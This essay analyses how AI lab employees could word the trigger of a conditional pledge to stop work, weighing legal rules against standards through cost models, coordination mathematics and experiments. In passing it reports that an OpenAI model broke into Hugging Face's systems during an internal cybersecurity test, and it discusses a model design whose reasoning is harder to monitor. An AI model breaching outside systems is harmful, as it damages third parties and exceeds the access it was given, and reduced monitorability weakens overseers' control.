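# Rules versus standards in drafting red lines for AI lab employee commitments

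## What a conditional pledge is, and what separates a rule from a standard

A conditional pledge is a promise by several people to take a stated step if a stated condition is met. Crowdfunding works in a similar way, with each backer agreeing to pay only if enough other people do too. In 2026 some employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to discuss using such pledges to influence their employers. A company can easily overrule or replace one engineer who objects to a risky decision, but its managers might decide differently if they knew beforehand that two hundred engineers would stop work on the same day.

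The employees who sign the pledge are the signatories. A red line is conduct by the company that they say they will not accept, and the trigger is the condition as the pledge words it. Signatories can agree on a red line but disagree about whether its trigger has been met. Most of a lab's staff might agree, for example, that the company must never release a model it cannot control, but the sentence they signed might not make clear whether it has just done so. No court enforces the pledge or settles such disputes. If a dozen people decide the trigger has been met and quit while everyone else stays, the company has little to fear. The wording therefore matters more than in an ordinary petition.

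### Who signs, what meets the trigger, and what signatories then do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, contains a draft pledge. A researcher who signs it promises to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign the same statement. The author left both numbers open and proposed first surveying lab employees to learn whether they would sign any version.

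The author's provisional list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories would give a secure website their real names and proof of where they work. Until the trigger was met, the site would keep the signatories' names confidential and publish only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names masked too. Anyone could revoke a pledge, and people who left their lab would be expected to do so. The author acknowledges having no risk-free way to check a work email address without alerting the employer. The promised step is deliberately loose, so signatories could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety work.

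This trigger depends only on a count. Once the organisers have set N and the list of labs, the tally shows whether the trigger is met, and nobody has to judge a company's behaviour or even know much about it. The advantage is that nobody walks out alone or has to reveal a confidential fact to prove that the time has come. The drawback is that company conduct plays no part. A lab could release a model that its own testers had condemned, and the signatories would have no obligation to act while the count was one short of N. A lab that had behaved well would still lose its researchers on the day the last required signature came in. This is no defect for an author who wants a general slowdown and the public attention that goes with it. A harder problem is that the lab with the least willing researchers can keep the pledge from taking effect anywhere. If N were 100, thousands of signatures in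 California would count for nothing while Alibaba had 99, and the author expects researchers at Chinese labs to face more government scrutiny than their Western peers. The post ends with questions for readers, including whether the condition should take a different form.

The obvious alternative is a conduct trigger, under which signatories act if a company does a particular thing. Scott Alexander sketched one in November 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his example, OpenAI's leadership orders its researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a model design whose reasoning is harder for overseers to monitor, and defends the order by saying that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. Organisers at OpenAI could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they said yes, OpenAI's leadership would lose that excuse, and staff at both companies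 could refuse together to build one. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still do so.

A conduct trigger ties the sacrifice to what signatories fear, but somebody has to find out that it has happened. Companies often keep design choices confidential, and an employee who tells colleagues at a rival firm about one may be dismissed for it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information. Alexander believes the accusations were false and that OpenAI was punishing people who happened to be close to a leak about its looped-transformer experiments. On either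 account, signatories whose trigger depends on internal facts should expect the company to guard those facts closely.

The subject of the trigger also affects how much legal protection signatories have. As Alexander describes US labour law, a company may not dismiss people for joining even an informal group of two or more workers, or for striking over workplace conditions, though it may hire replacements during a strike and then let the strikers go because their jobs are filled. Staff may also strike over safety matters unrelated to the workplace, but they then lose their protection against dismissal. A trigger about the staffing of safety teams, outside audits or the treatment of whistleblowers therefore gives signatories more protection than one about model design, though Alexander notes that his own example may be only borderline legal. He is a psychiatrist, so drafters would want advice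 from a labour lawyer. His main argument is that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens of them at once, whatever the law allowed, but no mass walkout over safety has yet tested this. Signatories on work visas have more to lose, because, as the LessWrong post points out, H-1B holders have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job.

### How far organising had gone by November 2026

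Technology workers made collective demands long before anyone proposed a pledge. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google employees campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and that Google announced it would not renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that he refuse all classified Pentagon work. Google instead signed a deal that allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI on classified work. In May staff at Google DeepMind in the UK voted to unionise, partly over such contracts. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely calls the vote a first for a frontier AI company.

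The largest show of numbers came in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported that more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen firms had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and credited the letter's wording, which called for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown and left out the worst risks so that people with quite different views could sign. But the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not promise to do anything themselves. Amodei could hardly have signed a threat to strike against his own company.

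Organisers moved closer to that kind of threat in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the technology. A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times described employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google comparing notes in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some of them urging executives to pause. That week Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which is meant to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Alexander wrote in November that the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other models of organisation. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to report on an episode in October in which pressure from inside seems to have worked.

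None of these accounts describes a conditional pledge in force, so drafters of a trigger based on a company's conduct have no tested text to copy. A confidential pledge could exist, but it would do little good as a threat if the company didn't know about it. In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, was still offering a strike across the labs, lasting two weeks to a month, as "an idea rather than a confident proposal". The strikers would demand progress towards an international pause, but he names no act by a company that would set off the strike.

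### Rules and standards

People drafting a pledge can borrow from legal thought, because legislators also choose between rules and standards when they write a prohibition. Textbooks explain the difference with two driving examples. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule. The legislature decides in advance what counts as too fast, and a police officer needs only the reading on the speed gun to apply it. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard. The legislature doesn't specify what reasonable driving is, so after a crash a court decides what it would have been given the road, weather and traffic. The large literature on this choice includes Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) and Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), both listed in the bibliography of the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics' *General Characteristics of Rules*. Kaplow compares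 the costs of settling a law's content before people act with the costs of settling it afterwards.

The definitions apply to a pledge with little change. A trigger is a rule if the drafters fix its content in advance, so that applying it only requires establishing the facts. It is a standard if somebody has to use judgement to work out its content after the event. But a pledge has no court whose ruling binds people who disagree with it, as a judge's ruling binds a driver who has been fined, so a signatory who thinks the other signatories are wrong can keep going to work. Unless the pledge names somebody to decide, each signatory decides alone whether the trigger has been met.

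Rules and standards are two ends of a scale, and few real provisions sit at either end. "No faster than 100, or 80 in rain" is close to a rule, but a driver and a police officer can disagree about whether drizzle is rain. "At a reasonable speed, and never above 100" combines a standard with a rule. Even a pure standard has undisputed cases, since no court would call it reasonable to drive at 150 past a school as the children come out. A drafter picks a point on the scale by deciding how much of the provision's meaning to settle now and how much to leave for later.

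This scale measures precision, or how much of a text's meaning is fixed in advance. Complexity, or how many distinctions the text draws, is a separate matter. A table of speed limits that varied with road type, vehicle weight and time of day would be complex and perfectly precise. "Drive reasonably, having regard to the weather, the traffic, the state of the vehicle and the experience of the driver" is longer than "drive reasonably" but hardly more precise, because a court must still weigh each factor and then weigh them all together. A precise trigger in a pledge can be short enough to remember. A committee that spends a month expanding one vague phrase into a page of considerations will feel that it has made the pledge more precise, but if every consideration calls for judgement, the signatories will have as much to argue about as before.

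Lawyers call a provision over-inclusive when it catches cases its drafters did not mean to catch, and under-inclusive when it misses cases they meant to catch. The speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but it catches a careful driver doing 105 on an empty, dry motorway and misses a driver doing 95 in fog. Both errors come from the rule's precision, since its drafters had to choose a number without knowing the circumstances. In principle a standard avoids these errors because whoever applies it can take the fog into account, but the people applying it may judge badly or differently from one another.

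Drafters sometimes knowingly accept over-inclusion. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April feared that the military would use the company's AI for lethal autonomous weapons, for mass surveillance, or in other "inhumane or extremely harmful ways". That last phrase is a standard, and nobody outside a classified programme could have checked whether Google was keeping to it. So the employees demanded that the company refuse all classified work, which presumably includes some harmless work. They argued that nothing narrower could guarantee that Google would prevent these uses, and they had a point about what outsiders can verify.

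Both errors are damaging in a pledge. If something harmless meets an over-inclusive trigger, signatories must either risk their jobs over it or break their word, and a company that has seen them break it once will not take the next pledge seriously. An under-inclusive trigger leaves them with no promise to act on when the harm they feared occurs in a form they had not described.

### Two bare wordings

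Two invented triggers, one near each end of the scale from rule to standard, illustrate the choice drafters face. Both are deliberately simple.

The first is "reckless deployment". Signatories would stop work if their company deployed a model recklessly. This is a simple standard. It addresses what many employees worry about, and it would cover dangers that nobody had thought of when they signed. To apply it, signatories would have to decide what level of risk is reckless, how much the company knew or should have known, and whether the benefits or competitors' behaviour count as an excuse.

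The second is "release of a model above a stated test score without a published outside evaluation". The drafters would name a test and a number, and signatories would then need to know the model's score, whether the company has released the model, whether an evaluation has been published, and whether an outsider carried out the evaluation. This red line is close to a rule, though people could still dispute whether a contractor paid by the company is an outsider, or whether a two-page summary is a published evaluation. It is over-inclusive when a harmless model scores above the threshold, and under-inclusive when a dangerous model scores just below it.

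The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how the two wordings can lead to different results. An OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not released the model, so the second trigger would not have been met, whatever the model's score and however serious the breach. Under the first trigger, signatories could have argued either way. Some would have called it reckless to run such a model where it could reach another company's systems, while others would have replied that a test is not a deployment.

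## The cost of settling a trigger's meaning before or after the event

The drafters of a pledge can define "reckless deployment" before anyone signs, or the signatories can work out what it means after their company has deployed something alarming. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that a rule usually costs legislators more to create than a standard does. A standard tends to cost more later, because people must interpret it when they decide how to act, and a court must interpret it again when it judges what they did. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can learn at little cost what it requires, which is easier with a rule.

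### Kaplow's comparison

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner first explains the model by assuming that nobody looks up the law before acting. The legislature then compares the one-time cost of working out a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. Suppose officials need 1,000 more hours to write a speed limit than to write "drive reasonably", and a court needs 10 more hours to judge each crash under the standard. The speed limit takes less total time if the legislature expects more than 100 crashes. For a kind of accident that happens twice in a decade, the legislature should write a standard and let the court decide what it requires.

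If people take legal advice before acting, their costs count too. In simplified notation, a rule is then cheaper when

D < (n × a) + (m × e)

Here D is the extra cost of writing the rule rather than the standard, n is the number of people who work out what the law requires before they act, and a is the extra cost to each of them of doing so under the standard. Similarly, m is the number of cases that reach a court, and e is the extra cost of deciding each one under the standard. Some people would look up a rule but wouldn't study the case law behind a standard. The legislature must also count the benefit of the better precautions these people take once they know the rule.

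D stays the same however often people use the law, while n and m grow with use, so frequent use favours a rule. Some evidence suggests that regulators behave this way. Diver reports in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* that, of four US agencies whose penalties he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the clearest penalty standard. Frequency matters less when no two cases are alike, because legislators might then need many rules to replace one standard, as Korobkin (2000) notes in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*.

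Posner doubts that legislators could use the model to choose between a rule and a standard. They would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcement, the likelihood of accidents and the price of legal advice. If they held enough hearings to learn all that, they would also know enough to write the rule. They could hold fewer hearings, just enough to make the choice, but they would first have to decide whether those were worth holding, and so on without end. He accepts, though, that such models help people notice what matters. Organisers of a pledge need little more than that, because some of the quantities they must compare differ so much in size that rough guesses will do.

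### One incident, five hundred readers

A pledge applies at most once, so on the ordinary reading of Kaplow's argument, the drafters should choose a standard. If they wrote a rule, they could spend months defining a test score for an event that never happens. No court will hear the case either, so the adjudication cost, m × e, drops out.

But the other term is large. Before risking their jobs, all the signatories must work out whether the trigger has been met, and a single incident makes them do it at the same time. They have little reason to do so if nothing happens, so the comparison for a pledge becomes

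D < p × n × a

where p is the chance that the company does something that makes signatories ask whether the trigger has been met, and n is now the number of signatories.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule takes 400 hours longer to draft than the standard "reckless deployment", and 500 people sign. After an alarming release, each signatory would spend 10 hours applying the standard, reading whatever documents are available and arguing with colleagues, but only one hour checking the facts under the rule. The rule would save 4,500 hours of interpretation, so it is worth drafting if the chance of such an incident is above about 9%. If an incident were certain, the rule would save time overall with 45 or more signatories. A group of 20 would do better to leave the wording open and discuss it after the incident.

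Whether settling the threshold in advance saves time depends on how the group drafts it. Diver observes that agreement takes more effort when more people are involved and their values differ more, so he expects large bodies to prefer vague wording, which requires less agreement. The July letter from AI company employees fits this prediction, since people with quite different views could accept its wording. If all 500 signatories insisted on debating the threshold for nine hours each, the drafting would use up all the time saved. To avoid this, a small group would have to write the rule and offer it to everyone else to take or leave.

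The standard takes less time than the rule if the signatories agree beforehand to accept a panel's finding. If five panelists spend 40 hours each and 500 signatories spend an hour each on the finding, the total is 700 hours, compared with 900 for the rule. This works only if the panel can see the evidence and the signatories trust the panel.

When the hours are spent also matters. Drafters can spread their 400 hours over a spring, but signatories debating what a standard means do so while the model is already running. Two weeks of evening discussions may give the company enough time to finish what it started. For a pledge meant to stop something, this delay may matter more than the number of hours.

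### Diver's tests for a legal text

The hours spent drafting are wasted if they produce a bad rule. Diver suggests judging a legal text by three qualities. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares, accessible if that audience can apply it to a concrete situation without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the drafters wanted.

Diver's example is a regulation on when airline pilots must stop flying. "No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday" is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to fit the purpose better, but people will interpret it in very different ways. A third version uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other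 measurements. The tables are objective and might even sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use. Adding an exception to the age limit for especially fit pilots doesn't help much, because "reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

A trigger based on one test score resembles the age limit, and "reckless deployment" resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. Drafters could also write something like the tables, with a different threshold for each combination of test results, safeguards and intended users. A lab's own evaluation team might be able to apply those thresholds, but a signatory who works on data centres probably could not.

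Diver warns against judging a text by its appearance, since "unreasonable risk" would be as transparent as "over 60" if all pilots happened to understand it that way. He proposes giving a random sample of the audience a series of hypothetical cases. Congruence is measured by the share of answers that match the drafters' own, transparency by the share of respondents who agree with one another, and accessibility by the average time they take to answer. He considers these measures expensive for a regulator and only a stand-in for the qualities themselves. Testing a pledge would be cheap, because twenty prospective signatories could work through 30 invented incidents in an afternoon. The organisers would learn before anyone signed whether people read the trigger in the same way.

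### Keeping a promise without a court

Without a court or panel, 500 signatories may each spend extra hours interpreting a standard without reaching a shared decision. Diver's research on regulation suggests using clear rules in this situation. Agencies with large, scattered enforcement staffs, as in workplace safety, tend to adopt very clear rules because supervisors can't watch every inspector. Signatories at several companies are even more scattered, and nobody supervises them.

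Courts also make standards clearer over time. In Korobkin's example, a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an apartment without heating is not habitable. Once later courts rely on that decision, the standard includes a rule that apartments must have heating. Signatories to a pledge that applies only once have no earlier decisions to rely on. The organisers could instead attach the incidents from Diver's experiment, each with an agreed answer, but signatories would still have to judge how closely the real event resembled any of them.

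A driver who misjudges what is reasonable may be fined, and so has a reason to find out. A signatory who wrongly decides that the trigger hasn't been met keeps a salary and isn't fined, while one who wrongly decides that it has been met may lose the job. Signatories therefore have an incentive to stay at work, and doubt about the wording gives them a respectable reason to do so.

Colleagues may make up for some of this. Posner discusses merchants who settle disputes without courts, cattle ranchers who help one another maintain fences, and diamond dealers who refuse to trade with anyone who has behaved badly. People in such groups cooperate partly because they expect to meet again and can punish cheats. AI research is also a fairly small field, and former colleagues might be reluctant to work with a signatory who broke a promise, but they would first have to recognise the breach. If a company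 releases a model above the stated score with no outside evaluation, everyone can see which signatories stayed. After a release that some people call reckless, a signatory who stays can claim to have thought it careful, and nobody can prove otherwise. Posner also cautions that such cooperation is harder to predict when there are more than two players and they have imperfect information.

He also treats some customs as signals. Reliable and unreliable merchants both want to look reliable, so people learn nothing from a gesture that is easy for everyone to make. Signing a pledge against "reckless deployment" is easy because a signatory who regrets it can always decide that the deployment wasn't reckless. A precise trigger would remove that way out, so fewer people would probably sign, but the company would have more reason to believe those who did.

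Standards have one advantage here. Posner argues that people sometimes keep to the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, but go further than a standard requires when their reputation is at stake. He borrows an example from the Soviet Union, where the state disapproved of motorcycle helmets because they came only from the West. No law banned them, but riders began wearing them only at night. A lab that feared its employees' judgement might likewise stay well away from anything they could call reckless, whereas a lab facing a test-score trigger would know exactly how far it could go. But Soviet citizens had reason to fear the state, which could deny them education and good jobs. A company has reason to fear its employees only if it expects them to walk out together, and a vague trigger makes a joint walkout less likely.

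Korobkin's survey of psychological research gives another reason to expect trouble with a standard. In one set of experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side the experimenters had assigned them. Signatories with valuable shares in the company may judge a release generously in the same way, and the company's executives will.

Hindsight also distorts judgement, because people who know that an event has happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Korobkin notes that even well-trained decision makers have difficulty avoiding this. After a release that caused serious harm, signatories would tend to call the decision reckless even if the risk had seemed small. After a dangerous release that happened to do no harm, they might well be too forgiving. An open standard would then produce walkouts after disasters but few after near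 misses, when a walkout could do the most good. With a test-score trigger, signatories check the score and the evaluation, neither of which depends on the outcome.

Clear rules can mislead people as well. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night. An inconsiderate neighbour will play music at 99, and a considerate one may do the same because they take the limit to be the community's view of what is polite. If a pledge sets its threshold at a score of 80, employees who would otherwise have objected to releasing a model that scored 79 may assume that their colleagues have agreed it is safe.

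Korobkin also describes standards based on custom, which are easier to apply. A manufacturer can learn its industry's customs more easily than it can weigh every cost and benefit, and a judge who asks about custom is less likely to be swayed by hindsight. A trigger could similarly refer to the testing other frontier labs do before release. Signatories could apply it fairly easily, but it would give them no grounds to object if all the labs cut their testing together.

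### False alarms and missed crossings

So far the comparison has mostly counted hours, but the worst costs of a badly worded trigger come from acting when the company has done nothing wrong, or from staying at work when it has. Let q be the probability, on the evidence a signatory has, that the company has crossed the red line. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Acting is the better choice when

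q × M > (1 − q) × F

If missing a crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, signatories should act once they think a crossing is more than 10% likely. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe would consider a miss far more than nine times as bad, and would want a trigger that covers too much rather than too little.

However, the public bears most of M, while the signatories bear most of F. A signatory who considered only personal consequences, and for whom a needless walkout would be nine times as bad as a missed crossing, would wait until the probability of a crossing passed 90%. Under a standard, each signatory chooses a threshold after the event, with a job at stake, whereas under a rule the drafters choose one for everybody beforehand, when they can still think about the public.

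Recent events at OpenAI may have raised F in employees' minds. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the three warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. If so, those colleagues will want stronger evidence before they join a walkout, whichever side is right about the dismissals.

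Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, is less worried about F, partly because firing striking AI researchers would probably make national news and embarrass the company. Publicity would protect strikers less after a false alarm, because a company that could show it had done nothing dangerous would have a much better story for reporters. The signatories would also find it harder to persuade people to strike a second time.

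Diver expects regulators to choose flexible or intricate texts where misclassifying a case does great harm, as with the death penalty, and very clear ones where offenders can easily hide what they do, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A pledge has both features, since a mistaken walkout or a missed red-line crossing could each do great harm and AI companies can hide a good deal, so his advice doesn't settle how flexible or clear its wording should be.

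Drafters can ease the conflict by changing what signatories promise to do. Korobkin notes that an over-inclusive rule does little damage when it is easy to follow. His example is a ban on all litter in a park, which covers harmless apple cores but is easy for picnickers to obey. Signatories who promise to resign need a trigger that almost never gives a false alarm, and they may have to accept missing some real crossings. If they promise to stop work for one day and demand an explanation, they can use a cruder rule with a lower threshold, because a false alarm would lose them only a day of work.

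## How signatories come to disagree over an open standard

Even a promise to stop work for one day achieves little if only a handful of signatories keep it. Enough of them have to conclude that the trigger has been met, and each needs to know that the others agree. An open standard makes both harder, because people who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether a release was reckless, and they can't predict from those facts how their colleagues will judge it.

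### A hundred signatories, sixty needed

Suppose 100 people have pledged to stop work after a "reckless deployment", and the company will give way only if at least 60 of them do so. The company then releases a model after thin testing. Each signatory reads about the release alone and decides whether it was reckless. Let p be the probability that any one of them decides it was. If they judge independently, the number who think the trigger has been met behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin:

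P(at least 60) = Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed from k = 60 to k = 100

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 100. When p is 0.5, an average of 50 signatories agree, and the chance that 60 or more do is only about 3%. That chance is 54% when p is 0.6 and 99% when p is 0.7. Modest changes in individual opinion can therefore decide the outcome. If a memo from management changed the minds of one in five would-be objectors, p would fall from 0.7 to 0.56, and the chance of reaching 60 would fall from 99% to about 24%.

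This assumes that everyone who thinks the trigger has been met stops work. A more cautious signatory would ask how many others will stop. Suppose a failed strike would be four times as bad for her as a successful one would be good. She should then join only if she thinks the strike has at least an 80% chance of success. When p is 0.6, the chance is at most 54%, so if every signatory reasons as she does, they will all stay at work, even though about 60 of them believe the company has been reckless.

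A higher p is not enough either. If p is 0.7, each objector is right to strike if everyone expects a strike, and right to stay at work if everyone expects the others to stay. Both outcomes are stable, and private conviction doesn't determine which one occurs. The seventy people who object must also learn of one another's objections and know that the others have learned of theirs.

Organisers could supply this knowledge with a sealed poll. Each signatory would report privately whether the trigger had been met, and the organisers would announce the result only if 60 said yes, so nobody would have to walk out alone. But a poll only reveals agreement that already exists, and if p were 0.5, it would still fall short 97% of the time.

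Signatories are also unlikely to judge independently, because they read the same leaks, listen to the same respected colleagues and receive the same email from the chief executive. The table compares independent judgement with two other cases. In one, shared information raises or lowers everyone's p by 0.2, with equal probability. In the other, all signatories reach the same verdict.

| Average chance that a signatory judges the trigger met | Chance of 60 or more, judging independently | Chance with a shared swing of 0.2 up or down | Chance if all judge alike |
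|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 49% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 99% | 51% | 70% |

An influence shared by all signatories can reverse the outcome of a pledge that would otherwise almost certainly have succeeded or failed. The result then depends on which way that influence pushes them, and their average opinion hardly matters. Under an open standard, the company has a good chance of supplying the influence, because its managers can explain their decision to everyone on the first day.

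Opinion may also split between companies. Suppose 50 signatories work at the company that released the model and 50 at a rival. The first group has heard the managers' side, so its p is 0.4, while p is 0.8 at the rival. The expected total is still 60, but only 20 of those people work for the company whose conduct is in question.

### Why enforcement without a court needs a public answer

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2012) studied a similar problem in a model of law without a state. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cut corners. Each buyer has her own way of judging whether she has been cheated, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can easily discover. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to deter him.

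Hadfield and Weingast show why an agreement between the buyers to boycott whenever either feels cheated would fail. The seller can't predict which shortcuts will offend, so he can't avoid them, and a buyer can't know when the other will feel wronged. Letting the buyers announce their grievances doesn't solve the problem, because the seller still couldn't predict the announcements.

Their solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the English common law. Everyone can predict the institution's classifications reasonably well, and when it finds that the seller has wronged either buyer, both boycott the seller. A buyer who doesn't join a boycott over a wrong to the other reveals that she no longer thinks the arrangement is worth supporting. The seller then stops fearing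 boycotts, and both buyers lose their protection.

A buyer can accept a classification that often differs from her own. Suppose, with invented figures, that she pays 60 for goods worth 100 to her, and that an undeterred seller cheats her one time in five by delivering something worthless. She expects a profit of 20 a round, which is what a one-round boycott costs her. Let r be the share of the wrongs she sees that the institution would also condemn. If boycotting restores deterrence, she saves 20 × r in each later round. If she values each round at 90% of the one before, all the later rounds together are worth nine times a single round, so the boycott pays when

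180 × r > 20

or when r is above about 11%. She needs more overlap than this if she doubts that the other buyer will join in.

Hadfield and Weingast's model of buyers boycotting a seller suggests that a signatory who thinks a panel defines recklessness too narrowly may still do better by following its findings than by acting on her own view. However, the buyers boycott because they expect to deal with the seller again. Signatories to a pledge that applies only once have no future dealings to protect, unless they expect to need one another for another red line. Signatories do have one advantage, because the boycott fails if a single buyer doesn't join, while a strike that needs 60 of 100 people can survive 40 absences. Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such a system could sustain itself, and leave open how people would set one up.

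The classification doesn't have to be a precise rule. It can consist of past decisions and a method for predicting the next one, as long as everyone arrives at the same prediction. Signatories need a single public answer on whether the trigger has been met. A precise trigger provides one if the facts are public, but an open standard does so only if someone the signatories have agreed to follow announces the answer.

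A public answer can guide people without any threat behind it. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) gives the example of a new society with no traffic customs, where drivers would obey a rule to drive on the right mainly because they wanted to avoid collisions. They would not need to fear punishment or respect the authorities, because the rule would tell them what other drivers were likely to do.

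### What experiments have found

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) concludes that where people differ morally about a rule's purpose, its literal meaning gives them an identifiable point on which to agree. When people in 15 countries decided which acts broke a rule, they generally went by its letter over its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied a good deal between countries. In a two-player game, participants had an incentive to give matching answers but could not communicate. This made them keep more closely to the literal meaning. The studies had 5,794 participants altogether.

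Their game resembles the position of signatories who must decide before they can safely talk. The word "reckless" is of little help to them because its literal meaning is already a moral judgement.

People can disagree even about a literally worded rule. In *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024) gave 119 online participants eight simple rules and the purpose of each. In one, Mary banned shoes in her house to keep it clean. Participants had up to eight seconds to decide whether each of a series of guests had broken the rule. They answered yes 95% of the time when the conduct violated both the words and the purpose, as when a guest dirtied the carpet with muddy sneakers. They did so 65% of the time when it violated only the words, as when a guest in new sneakers left the floor clean, and 26% of the time when it violated only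 the purpose, as when a barefoot guest's bleeding toe stained the carpet. In a further experiment, 124 people judged whether the guest had complied, and their answers followed the same pattern in reverse.

In the model of 100 signatories, a probability of 65% gives about a seven-in-eight chance of reaching 60, and 26% gives almost none. Signatories agree reliably only when a company's conduct violates both the trigger's wording and its purpose. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the participants were answering quickly about household rules and had nothing to lose. Even so, a third of them departed from the plain words in an easy case, and signatories to a real pledge would have much stronger motives to do so.

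In *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) compared rules with standards. The two had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did. Signatories will almost always have some such information, because they can see who has come to work. The wording of a pledge may therefore matter more in an office where people talk than among strangers filling in a questionnaire.

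Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied promises in an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Each group of ten had to contribute enough poker chips to a common pool to avoid a "catastrophe" that would take €15 from every member. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, knowing that these pledges were not binding.

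Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the value at the end. The wider the range, the less an extra chip within it is worth. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, an extra €1 chip cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it. If the range runs from 140 to 160, the chip cuts the risk by only five points, worth €0.75, and a selfish player will keep the money. After allowing for the €0.05 that each chip returns, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that cooperation should collapse once the range was wider than 15.8 chips.

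The results came close to the prediction. Eight of the ten groups that knew the exact threshold avoided catastrophe. When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. When it was 100 to 200, only one group reduced the risk, by 7%.

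Players contributed less and broke their pledges more often as the threshold became less certain. With a certain threshold, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had promised. That share fell to 80%, 55%, 46% and then 18% as the range of possible thresholds widened, although the average threshold stayed the same. If 100 signatories each had an independent 80% chance of keeping their word, at least 60 would almost certainly act, but if each had a 55% chance, the probability of at least 60 acting would be only about 18%.

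The comparison with a pledge is imperfect because the students were unsure how much effort they needed to make, whereas signatories to an open standard are unsure whether the moment to act has come. The students' situation is closest to a pledge whose signatories don't know how many strikers it would take to move the company. Still, both the students and the signatories to an open standard have to decide whether one more contribution is worthwhile, and uncertainty gives them less reason to make it.

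In another respect, the students had an easier task, because they knew the exact odds and watched a wheel settle the matter. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds had generally used known probabilities. Nobody can tell signatories the odds that a release was reckless, and they will have no similar way to settle who was right.

The self-serving judgement that Korobkin describes could add to the problem. In experiments on shared resources, people who are less certain how much there is are more likely to overestimate it and take too much. *On the Provision of Public Goods* lists optimism and egoism among the possible explanations. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a pledge could fail even without this bias, since an honest player had enough reason to hold back.

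### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as its own employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study AI safety: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics immediately said the agreements fell short of the pledge.

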